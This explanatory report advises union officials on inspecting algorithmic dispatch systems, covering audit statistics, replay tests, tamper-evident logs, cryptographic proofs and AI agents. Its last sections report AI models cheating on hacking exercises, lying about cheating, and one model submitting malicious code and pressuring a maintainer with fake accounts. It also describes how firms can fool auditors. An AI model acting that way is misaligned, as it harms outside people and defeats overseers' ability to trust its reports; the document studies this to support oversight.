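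The official should pick the records herself, for example by using a random-number app in front of the manager to choose from a numbered list of suspensions. If riders say that the bad suspensions happen on Sunday nights, she has a better chance of finding one by reading only the Sunday-night records, but if she finds none, she can't conclude anything about suspensions at other times.

A programmer who can read the code may be able to establish more. If only two parts of the program can suspend an account, and both wait for a reviewer's approval, the software can't skip the review. Staff might still disable an account by hand, as a Foodinho employee did.

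Nobody can work out an AI model's behaviour by reading its code in this way. But Charnock and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who can see the probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs can estimate its behaviour more accurately than they could by sampling outputs alone.

### How many offers make a pattern?

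Suppose the official suspects that the dispatcher favours men. Unlawful discrimination is one of the four risks that firms must consider under the New South Wales Act. The log shows each time a rider was free when an order came up nearby, and whether the rider was offered it. Men were offered the order 50% of the time and women 45%. She needs to know how many records would make a gap this size unlikely to be due to chance.

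The usual conventions are to accept a 5% risk of seeing a gap that isn't there and to want an 80% chance, known as the power of the test, of detecting one that is. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of records she needs from each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560$$

A gap of ten points would need fewer than 400 per group.

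One busy rider might generate 1,560 records in a few months, but those records would be a poor guide to other riders' records because, for example, some riders wait outside popular restaurants and others don't. To allow for this, statisticians take the number of records they would need if every record were independent and multiply it by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of records per rider and $\rho$ measures how alike one rider's records are, usually from 0 to 1.

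With 40 records per rider and a $\rho$ of 0.05, an invented but modest figure, the multiplier is 2.95. The official needs about 4,600 records from 115 women, and the same numbers for men. If she collected 400 records per rider instead of 40, she would still need 82 women. She should therefore ask for more riders rather than more weeks of records. Sixty riders pooling their own files couldn't reliably detect a gap this small, however many years of work the files covered.

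A firm could supply evidence of how its software treats different groups without giving access to the software or naming anyone. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated software that the tax authority used to look for fraud in childcare allowance claims. The institute had only tables that counted the software's right and wrong decisions for each gender. It couldn't query the software or see the data behind a decision, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

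Zaccour and colleagues also simulated audits with real American records, including those of about 25,800 people released on parole in Georgia. Adding random noise to the tables to protect individuals hardly affected the results, unless the noise was very heavy or the sample small. A firm that refuses on privacy grounds to give a union a log could therefore still provide such tables.

Small samples of individual records were a bigger problem. In one case, the software was seven percentage points more likely to label Black people than white people as future reoffenders. Yet a quarter of the simulated audits with 500 records, and over a tenth of those with 1,000, found that white people were the disadvantaged group. The researchers also retrained the software for each simulation, so sampling error alone would mislead an auditor less often. Even so, a union that published findings from 500 records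 could accuse the firm of favouring the group it was disadvantaging.

### The hour and the district

A large number of records doesn't make a comparison fair. Suppose the dispatcher treats women and men identically and offers free riders 60% of nearby orders at dinner time and 40% in the afternoon. Half of the men's records come from each period, so their average is 50%. Three-quarters of the women's records come from the afternoon, so theirs is

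$$0.25 \times 60\% + 0.75 \times 40\% = 45\%$$

The whole five-point gap then comes from the hours that people work.

Differences in where men and women work can hide a real gap in the same way. Suppose the dispatcher does cut women's chances by five points, from 60% to 55% in the city centre and from 40% to 35% in the suburbs. If three-quarters of the women's records and half of the men's come from the centre, both groups average 50%. The official would find no gap and might end the inspection.

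To avoid these mistakes, she can use a spreadsheet to sort the records by time band and district, then compare women with men within each combination. But with six time bands and ten districts, 1,560 records leave an average of only 26 per combination, so she would probably need a statistician to combine the results. No one can adjust for things the log leaves out, such as how long a rider waited at a restaurant with her phone on silent.

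An innocent explanation is also not always a defence. If women get fewer offers because they work afternoons, a firm that rewards dinner-time work may still be putting women at a disadvantage. Foodinho's excellence score, for example, rewarded working weekend dinners. An analyst who compared only riders with the same score could miss the unfairness that the union was looking for.

The complaint about bonuses is somewhat easier to test, because the official can compare the same rider when she is close to a bonus and when she is far from one. This removes fixed differences between riders, though the official still has to match the hour and the district.

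### Running Friday night again

Even after careful matching, the firm can suggest some other cause that nobody recorded. A replay test deals with this by running a logged case through the software a second time with one input changed. For the bonus complaint, an engineer would:

1. Take a logged batch of orders and free riders from a Friday evening, with the settings and software version in force at the time.
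2. Run it unchanged and check that the offers match the log.
3. Change one rider's record so that she is ten deliveries short of her bonus instead of one.
4. Run it again and compare the offers.

If the rider gets an order in the second run that she missed in the first, her distance from the bonus made the difference, because the weather, the hour and the other riders were the same in both runs. One such case proves that bonus progress can affect an offer, and a random sample of batches would show how often it does. If 300 random replays changed nothing, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1% of such cases, with 95% confidence.

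Researchers have developed several safeguards for replays of other kinds of software. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how AI search agents choose which documents to cite, replayed logged sessions with one thing changed, such as the order of two documents. Before each run, a program compared the altered session with the original and would have stopped the trial if anything else had changed. All 452 trials passed this check. A union official could ask for a similar comparison, which is easier to read than code.

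The engineer also has to recalculate everything that depends on the change. *FunnelAudit* (2026), which deals with multi-stage recommendation software, starts each replay at the earliest stage affected and reruns all the later ones. This would matter a great deal for the punctuality offset, because each new weight in Meituan's formula depends partly on the old one. An engineer who put the offset back to two but kept the weights stored from the real evening would find that the change made almost no difference, and might report this in good faith.

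A replay can also miss a cause that acts through an input with a different name. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a test that runs the software twice for each applicant, once with the applicant's real details and once after neutralising those that stand in for a protected characteristic such as gender. If the decision changes, the test shows that those details affected it, but it can't detect the influence of details that nobody thought to neutralise. Similarly, the dispatcher may have no input called "distance from bonus" but use "deliveries completed today", which would have much the same effect.

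Replays work best over short periods. After a few minutes with a different offset, riders would be in different places from where they really were, so the firm would have to guess what they would have done for the rest of the evening. A replay could show that raising the offset from two to five gave riders less time for each trip, but not that the shorter times caused the three crashes in April.

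The official can't run any of this herself, but she can choose the evening, the rider and the input, and watch the result. The firm may say that days of an engineer's time go beyond reasonable assistance. It may also not have kept the inputs, in which case nobody can replay anything.

### How much access is enough?

Outsiders have often had to inspect systems without the company's help. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) set out six ways for regulators to inspect social media platforms. Regulators could read the code, survey users, collect public pages automatically, query the system through a programming interface, create fake accounts or pool data from volunteers. Fake accounts are less practical on a delivery app, because an inspector using a fake rider account would have to deliver customers' orders.

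In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors of AI systems needed more than the black-box access that companies mostly gave outsiders at the time. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, and an auditor who sees only outputs can't examine the parts of a system separately. A company that knows the tests can also correct its system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Cen and Alur were more optimistic later that year, writing that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the answers come from the system in use.

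*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested how much access matters. The researchers trained 1,650 small programs that gave yes-or-no predictions and treated two groups differently by a known amount. They then trained auditing programs to estimate this gap from between 4 and 100 of each program's answers. Using more answers or a larger auditing program reduced the average error by up to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the program's inner workings reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, probably because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

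By contrast, when the researchers simulated a developer who passed off one query's answer as another's, auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at spotting the swap, however many queries they made. Auditors did better when they could see the program's inner workings.

The programs in these experiments were tiny and had only five inputs each, so the exact figures won't carry over to a dispatch system, but the broad pattern is still useful to a union in negotiations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access to a model's internals, the auditor can ask for more data or computing power instead. A union that wants to compare women with men would do well to accept that trade, but it should refuse if it suspects that the firm is doctoring the answers.

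### How well do lay people find faults?

With a suitable tool, people without technical training can find real faults in software. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) asked 17 such people to examine a model that rates how toxic online comments are. Each person rated a few comments, and the tool predicted how they would rate the rest and showed where they would disagree with the model. The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified and some that had received less attention, such as the model flagging slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed.

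In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), teenagers tried to make search engines and image generators go wrong. The researchers agreed with all 32 faults the teenagers logged. But many of the teenagers came from science and technology programmes, and the study couldn't show how many faults they missed.

Lay people are less good at identifying every group a system might harm. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave 110 people descriptions of government systems, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing, and asked who might suffer from them. Although 81.5% named at least one group that the researchers had expected, people named only about half of the expected groups on average, and they often overlooked age and gender. The researchers chose the expected groups themselves, so some of these misses may be reasonable disagreements. An official could still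 benefit from taking a checklist to an inspection.

An official's confidence is also a poor guide to whether she has understood what she sees. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard that shows how fairly a program suggests job vacancies to different groups. They tested it on 35 job seekers and 35 human resources employees, using invented data with biases built in. Forty-two of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic they had chosen, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women".

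Participants who found the right group understood the fairness measures no better than those who didn't. Half of the participants scored 43% or less on a test of understanding after using the dashboard. Those already familiar with graphs and statistics were more likely to feel they understood it, but this feeling was only weakly related to their scores. The best predictor of finding the right group was time spent on the task, which is an argument against letting a firm limit an inspection to half an hour. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers, so a manager may be just as confused as the official carrying out the inspection.

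Verheyden and colleagues made the task easier by displaying the worst-off groups prominently. At the delivery firm, someone would first have to decide which groups and outcomes to display, and the firm itself would make that decision if it built the dashboard.

Explanations can make people worse at spotting errors. In an experiment described in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then change their minds. When the AI was wrong, written explanations were the type that most often misled people with no experience of AI, who accepted the bad suggestion in 73.3% of the cases the researchers counted. For people with experience, it was bar charts, at 59.0%.

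Expertise in the subject doesn't necessarily help people recognise a biased system either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that came with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

None of these studies involved union officials or dispatch software, and an official who distrusts the firm may be harder to mislead than a volunteer in an experiment. She would still be wise to write down what she expects to find, then look at the records before the manager explains them.

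### What non-experts do better

People who work under a system can keep an analyst from measuring the wrong thing, as Uber's drivers did when they pointed Binns and colleagues to waiting time. An analyst at a delivery firm might spend a month checking whether the dispatch system shares orders fairly, when the riders' main worry is that it sends them at night down a road with no cycle lane.

Workers also see the system in conditions that a test may never reproduce, such as a flooded underpass or a restaurant that marks food as ready when it isn't. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes this point about outside researchers and users in general, but notes that a company's own staff have the deepest technical access.

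Non-expert inspectors also have blind spots. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) describes workshops on search engines in which users identified harms that technical tests would probably have missed, but the users had also learned to look for some kinds of error and overlook others. Training can change what people look for. After a short lesson on bias, one group of teenagers increased the share of their tests that concerned identity, such as race or gender, from 11% to 48%. A union whose members mostly complain about suspensions may likewise need a reminder to ask about pay.

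Non-experts can be especially good at spotting false records, because they know what happened. One teenager in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* who crocheted saw that a generated picture didn't show real crochet stitches. Another knew enough about sharks to notice that an image showed the wrong species. A programmer without this knowledge would probably have accepted both pictures.

Workers may also recognise doubtful entries in a log that would look normal to an analyst. The log might show that a rider declined six offers between 7 and 8 pm, when she was in a basement car park with no signal. It might name a reviewer who approved a suspension at 3 am, although every rider knows that the office closes at 11. Such entries are plausible, since *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites research in which some staff described colleagues changing the timing or content of records kept for accountability,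 or falsifying them.

An official can therefore learn a lot by showing a page of the log to the people named in it, if privacy law allows, and asking them whether it is true. If the records are genuine, she needs roughly the following access and skill for each claim.

| Claim | Access | Skill | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule or target exists | Settings page, document or code | Knowing what to ask for | Very high if she finds it, low if she doesn't |
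| The firm applied it to a particular rider | Full log entry for the decision | Arithmetic for a simple rule, an engineer for a dispatcher | High |
| Something never happens | Random sample of records, or a search of the whole log | Careful reading | One counterexample disproves it; a clean sample of $n$ only limits the rate to about $3/n$ |
| Outcomes differ between groups | Thousands of records from many riders, with hour and district, or tables of counts | A spreadsheet, and preferably a statistician | Good for large gaps, poor for small ones |
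| One factor causes the difference | Replay of logged cases with their original inputs and settings | An engineer to run it, while the official chooses the cases | High for the cases replayed, lower for how riders would have reacted |

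## How can an inspector tell whether what is shown is the system in use?

A union official can read a settings page correctly and still be wrong about the riders' app, because the page may belong to a test copy of the dispatch software. Software firms often keep such copies to try out changes, and they can look just like the system in use. A log can also mislead her if it is incomplete. An Excel sheet holds at most 1,048,576 rows, so a month of job offers from a large city might not fit, and a manager could unknowingly hand over a log that stops partway through the month.

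*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions two cases at Meta, Facebook's owner. Data that Meta had given to researchers contained inconsistencies, and critics pointed out that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of it. Neither case proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone, but deliberate deception could produce the same discrepancies, and an inspector looking at a screen can't distinguish it from a mistake.

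### Volkswagen's two modes

The best-known deliberate case involves the German carmaker Volkswagen. American regulators test a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States when their supervisors realised that it could not both meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. The engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the published pattern and ran the emission controls properly only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States.

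The regulators had the right cars, good instruments and plenty of expertise, but they got the wrong answer because the company could predict the test conditions.

Outside researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with a portable instrument. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that the team drove one car for nearly 4,000 kilometres, and that two of the three were also tested in the Californian regulator's laboratory for comparison. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions standard by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The project award was about $69,000,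 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on the study.

The measurements didn't show what caused the difference, though. When regulators asked about it, Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months blaming innocent technical problems. In March 2015, employees of its subsidiary Audi told California's regulator that their larger engines didn't have the same problem. Those engines also had cheating software, but the regulator approved the 2016 models for sale the next day. The regulators learned the truth about the smaller engines only in August 2015, after they had threatened not to certify the next year's cars and an employee had disobeyed his superiors' instructions by telling them.

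Union members use the dispatch system every day, so their records can stand in for a road test, which the union can't run itself. Like the West Virginia team, the union might find a discrepancy and still need a regulator to get the reason for it. American regulators also changed their methods. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency began screening for software that cheats emissions tests in September 2015, and a later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had been used to detect its violations.

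### What an explanation is worth

In New South Wales, a company might offer an official an explanation of the system instead of access to it. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a reading of "reasonable assistance" under which either would be enough.

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) describes a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as white shoes. Someone he refuses can check that her shoes are white, but not that everyone in white shoes is refused. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a company explaining a single decision to a remote user can always find an acceptable reason that fits the facts, so one explanation can't show that the real reason was lawful.

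An inspector can prove that a company is concealing a factor by finding two people who are alike in everything the company admits to considering but who got different decisions. For example, if a club says it turned someone away for wearing white shoes but lets in someone else wearing them, the shoes weren't the reason. A system that uses a hidden factor always has at least one such pair, but finding it may take a long search.

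To see how long finding a contradiction might take, the researchers trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records and changed four details, such as age, that a lender might not want to admit using. Changing one detail altered the decision in 0.27% to 2.27% of tests, depending on the detail. Changing all four at once altered it in 4.25%. At that rate, an inspector would need about 70 tests for a 95% chance of finding a contradiction, compared with about 1,100 at 0.27%. Finding none would not prove that the company was telling the truth.

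The argument assumes that the user sees only decisions and explanations, and that a stated reason applies to everyone, but real firms often give vaguer reasons. If a firm says it suspended a rider "for reasons including cancellations", no comparison with another rider can contradict it. An official would do better to ask whether the firm suspends every rider with five cancellations in a week. If the manager says yes, the union needs no technical skill to look for a rider who had five that week and kept her account.

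Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied the case where a platform gives an auditor special answers without changing how it treats its users. The auditor checks the answers against her own data. The researchers prove that if the platform knows what data she will use, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. They assume that her data would never make an honest platform look dishonest, and that some set of answers would pass the checks for both fairness and honesty.

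Keeping the data private helps, but not always enough. In simulations with American census records and photographs of celebrities, a platform could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Giving the auditor more examples, up to 5,000, reduced the gap the platform could hide to almost nothing in one of four set-ups, where the task was judging whether someone was smiling. Doctored answers stand out in that task because it is easy. In the other three set-ups, the platform could still hide some unfairness. The simulations deliberately favour the platform, which sees all the auditor's questions at once and knows who is asking.

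A union should get the firm's log before it reveals its members' screenshots. If it attaches the screenshots to its complaint, a dishonest firm will know which log entries have to be right.

### Keeping the log

An official also needs the log to be kept until she arrives. As Volkswagen prepared to confess to fraud, its American lawyers drafted an order telling staff to keep relevant documents, and the German parent issued its own version on 1 September 2015. In a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that one of its lawyers had told engineers beforehand that the order was coming and that they should check their documents. Several took this as advice to delete them. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. The company pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice as well as the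 fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*.

A firm's duty to preserve records should begin as soon as it receives notice of an inspection, because evidence can be lost between the notice and any later order. The duty should cover the log, settings history, software versions and stored inputs. The firm should also have to switch off automatic deletion, which can destroy evidence unintentionally.

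The clause on assistance in NSW Parliament's 2026 bill doesn't mention preserving records, though SafeWork's guidelines may be able to cover this. Meanwhile, an official can ask the firm in her notice to keep all records since 1 February, which requires no expert help. The request may not bind the firm, but if the firm read it and then deleted its log, it would have difficulty claiming that the deletion was routine.

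Such a request cannot recover records that have already been deleted. If the imaginary delivery firm deletes job offers after 30 days, the offers from 14 March, when it raised the punctuality offset, will be deleted on 13 April. The three crashes that prompted the complaint happened in April, so the union might not have heard about all of them by then.

### Fingerprints for files

A firm can use a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, to show that a file has not changed since March. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can make a different file with the same hash.

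Suppose the firm's software automatically emails the union a hash of the settings file whenever someone changes it, and the union receives one on 14 March. In May, the union official asks for the settings that were in force that day and runs a free program on a copy of the file to compute its hash. If the two hashes match, she has the file that existed in March. If someone has since changed the offset from five to two, the hashes will differ.

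The hash shouldn't reveal the offset to the union in March, but if the file contained only one small number, anyone could find it by hashing every number from 1 to 20 and checking which hash matched. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file and disclosing that number only at the inspection.

Hashes take very little time and storage. *NanoZK* (2026), a method for checking language models, uses 32-byte hashes that take about 192 microseconds each. The official can compare two hashes without help, but only if the firm started sending them before the dispute. A hash that never leaves the firm is useless, because whoever changes the file can also replace the hash.

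A more elaborate fingerprint, called a commitment, could protect a whole log. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a commitment fixes a large body of data and lets the data's owner later reveal chosen parts and prove that they belong to the original data. In one common design, a program hashes each record, then combines and hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains.

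This would make the official's random sample of 300 suspensions much more trustworthy. The firm gives her the single hash for all 20,000 suspensions before she chooses her 300. For each one she chooses, the firm supplies the record and 15 other hashes (480 bytes in total), which a program uses to confirm that the record was in the original log. The firm can't alter a record after learning that she has picked it, and she never sees the other 19,700. She can choose the sample without help, but an engineer would have to set up the rest.

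A valid hash doesn't prove that a record is true. If a manager enters a false reason for a suspension, the record's hash will still be valid. A hash of the settings file also doesn't prove that the dispatcher was using that file.

### What the riders wrote down

Riders' own records can catch entries that were false from the start. If a firm has altered or removed 5% of its job offers at random, and riders have screenshots of 60 offers, the chance that all 60 match the log is

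$$0.95^{60} \approx 4.6\%$$

The official would therefore have about a 95% chance of noticing, and the comparison would take only patience. But a dishonest firm wouldn't alter entries at random. It might leave union activists' records alone and change other people's, so the most useful screenshots come from riders the firm doesn't know are helping.

The firm may fairly point out that people can fake screenshots too, but matching records from 20 riders who don't know each other would be hard to dismiss. Still, riders can only record what reached their phones. They can show that in mid-March the app began allowing 19 minutes instead of 22 for the same trip, but not which setting caused the change.

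An official can also check the screen she is shown by having a member nearby log in to the app and asking the manager to find that rider on the dispatcher's map. The rider's position and next offer should match those on the phone. This takes a few minutes and would expose most test copies. To check that the settings page also belongs to the live system, she can ask for the log entry for that offer and see which version of the settings it records.

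### Proving which model ran

A firm can use cryptography to show that a particular model produced a particular result, without revealing the model. It commits to the model in advance and supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each result. The proof is data showing that the committed model produced that result from the given input. Xia and colleagues write that checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds, but that producing one takes far more computation than running the model.

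Most of the published proving times are for language models, which handle text in short pieces called tokens. One system took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside it) had processed 2,048 tokens once. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take about 18 days. Newer methods prove a whole answer at once instead of starting again for each token, and proving times have fallen quickly. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single high-end chip, or 2,000 tokens in 38 seconds.

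Another approach, from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), would suit an inspector who wants to choose her own test. It proves how well a committed model performs on inputs that an auditor picks. For a 512-token test, the proof took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, so proof time grew much more slowly than model size.

Some checks take less computing time but require the inspector to download more data. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter proof that reveals only the values along a path through the model's calculation. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof for the same kind of model took 388 seconds. But the lighter proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for the full one.

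Secure hardware is the main alternative. A sealed part of a processor runs the program and signs a statement identifying the program, usually by its hash. Xia and colleagues describe this as fast, but the inspector has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the sealed part. A union might well accept that, since a chipmaker has no stake in how long riders get for each trip.

These figures don't show what it would take to prove the work of a delivery dispatcher. Its prediction models are probably much smaller than a language model, but it also runs an optimiser across a whole city every half minute or so. The firm would have to include the offset in what it commits to, or the proof would cover the model but not the setting that matters. Even a perfect proof would confirm only that the dispatcher ran with an offset of five, not that the location data was right or that five was safe.

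With either method, a union official could run a program that displays "valid", but she would need an expert to tell her exactly what the firm had proved.

### Two days' warning

The official in New South Wales has to give at least 48 hours' notice, and the firm can change an offset from five back to two in about a minute. Whether this would deceive her depends mostly on what the firm had set up before the notice arrived. If the union already holds the hash from 14 March, editing the file won't help the firm, because the edited file won't match the hash. But if the firm calculates its first hash the day after the notice, it can change the offset to two beforehand and the file will match. Two days is also far too short to build a system of proofs, so a legislature that wanted them would have to require them in advance.

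Longer notice can leave her with less evidence. If she gives the maximum 14 days' notice and the firm keeps deleting offers after 30 days, nearly half the log that existed when the notice arrived will be gone by the time she visits. She should therefore give the minimum notice, ask the firm to keep several months of records, and not reveal which evenings she intends to look at.

The riders can also check whether the app changes during the notice period. Suppose they have recorded how long it allows for one familiar trip at Friday dinner time, and it has been 19 minutes every week since mid-March. The firm receives notice of the inspection on a Wednesday, and that Friday the app allows 22 minutes. The firm could say that it fixed the problem as soon as it heard about it, which would be a good answer unless the app went back to 19 minutes after the inspection.

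## What changes when the system is a general-purpose model or an AI agent?

Ordinary dispatch software treats similar situations in much the same way each week, so a rider who times the same trip every Friday can detect a changed setting. Software built on a general-purpose AI model may treat similar situations differently even from one week to the next. These models can do many kinds of work because their makers train them on huge amounts of text and other data. An AI agent is a program in which such a model chooses and carries out a series of steps, using other software, with little supervision.

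Suppose the imaginary delivery firm replaces its dispatch rules with an agent built on another company's model. The optimiser still matches most orders to riders, but the agent now sets the punctuality offset every half hour, chooses between riders who are about equally well placed, answers riders' complaints and recommends suspensions. It has two pages of instructions in ordinary English, including to keep deliveries punctual and to ignore how close any rider is to a bonus.

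### Instructions that anyone can read

The union official can read an agent's instructions without knowing any code, which is an advantage over the old settings page. But the instructions are weaker evidence of what the system does. If the settings page showed an offset of five, the optimiser used five unless another setting overrode it. An agent told to ignore bonuses might still take them into account on some evenings.

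*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested how far instructions can control a model. It gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Some models cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often.

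An instruction telling an AI agent to hold back orders from riders near a bonus would still be damning. But if the official reading the agent's instructions finds only good ones, she can't tell from them what the agent did.

The agent's decisions can also vary between runs, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and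 organisations in 9 of 43 runs. An inspector who watched one run, picked at random, would have had a 79% chance of seeing none of these actions, and one who watched three would have had about a 50% chance.

This spoils the simplest kind of replay test. With the old software, one changed offer could prove that a rider's distance from her bonus mattered. Suppose the agent, given exactly the same Friday-night case, picks a certain rider 60% of the time. Two runs with nothing changed will then disagree with probability

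$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$$

so a single different result means very little. To detect a drop from 60% to 50% reliably, an engineer would need about 385 runs of each version of the case. That sounds like a lot, but a computer can do them overnight, whereas a union that needs records from more riders has to go out and find the riders.

Asking what changed in March also becomes less useful. If the change was a new version of the model, made by another company, the firm's settings history might not show it. Companies that sell access to models often let customers stay on a specific version for a while, but they eventually retire it, and the firm then can't rerun the decisions made with it. The official should therefore ask which version of the model the log records for each decision.

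The manager can explain the agent's instructions and which software it can use, but not why the model picked one rider over another. The model's maker may not know either. AISI's researchers read everything Mythos 5 wrote as it reasoned, but they still describe their evidence about the causes of its behaviour as relatively indirect.

### Who holds what

Under the EU's AI Act, the delivery firm is both the agent's deployer, because it uses the agent, and its provider, because it built the agent and runs it under its own name. A firm that rented a general-purpose assistant and started using it to manage riders could also become a provider under Article 25. An agent that recommends suspensions is almost certainly high-risk. The model's maker is the provider of the model rather than the agent, and has different duties under the Act.

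| Role | What it holds | What the Act requires | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's maker | Weights, training data, its own test results | Give authorities technical documentation on request, and tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| Delivery firm as provider of the agent | Instructions, list of connected software, its own tests | Write technical documentation for authorities and design the agent to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
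| Delivery firm as deployer | Log of the agent's inputs and decisions, names of the staff who supervise it | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives that it uses the system | 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model makers since 2 August 2026. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties in the table unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

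The six-month rule would help because a firm that now deletes job offers after 30 days would probably have to keep the agent's records for much longer. But under the Act, the union gets only the notice and has no right to see those records.

The firm also has to document a system without being able to examine its most important part. Article 25 therefore requires the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. The model's maker could satisfy this with a general account of the model's abilities, without explaining how the model chooses between two riders in Florence. In New South Wales, an official could ask for the instructions and the log, but the firm couldn't show her the model's weights because it doesn't have them.

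If the firm buys a finished agent from another company, that company may hold the agent's instructions and some of its logs. The manager may then be able to show the official little more than a chat window.

The Platform Work Directive limits how far an agent can replace a manager. Article 10 requires a human being to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The agent could still assemble the case against the worker, and a member of staff who reads only the agent's summary may have little basis for disagreeing. A court in Amsterdam found a similar weakness in Uber's human reviews.

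### Why asking the model isn't inspection

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows why an official who asks the agent in a chat window whether it holds back orders from riders near a bonus shouldn't rely on the answer.

On long tasks, the software around a model saves space by periodically replacing the record of the model's earlier work with a summary. The AISI researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Then they either let the model continue its task, while a simulator imitated the internet, or asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

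After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

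At the delivery firm, the agent might reply that it ignores bonuses because it was instructed to. That reply could describe the instructions accurately and still be wrong about what happened on Friday night. The same problem arises if a suspended rider asks for an explanation under the GDPR and the firm pastes in the agent's answer. The EU Court requires the firm to explain the procedure "actually applied" to her data, and an answer the model composes afterwards may not describe it.

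Models also give false answers about what they have done. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, writes that five models took part and that most did not admit to cheating when asked.

The notes a model writes while it works are more useful than its later answers, and Järviniemi and colleagues call them crucial to understanding the incident. But they leave a lot out. In runs where a model attacked, its notes mentioned possible harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for concluding that they were simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such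 files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found, from any model, supported the conclusion that let the attack continue.

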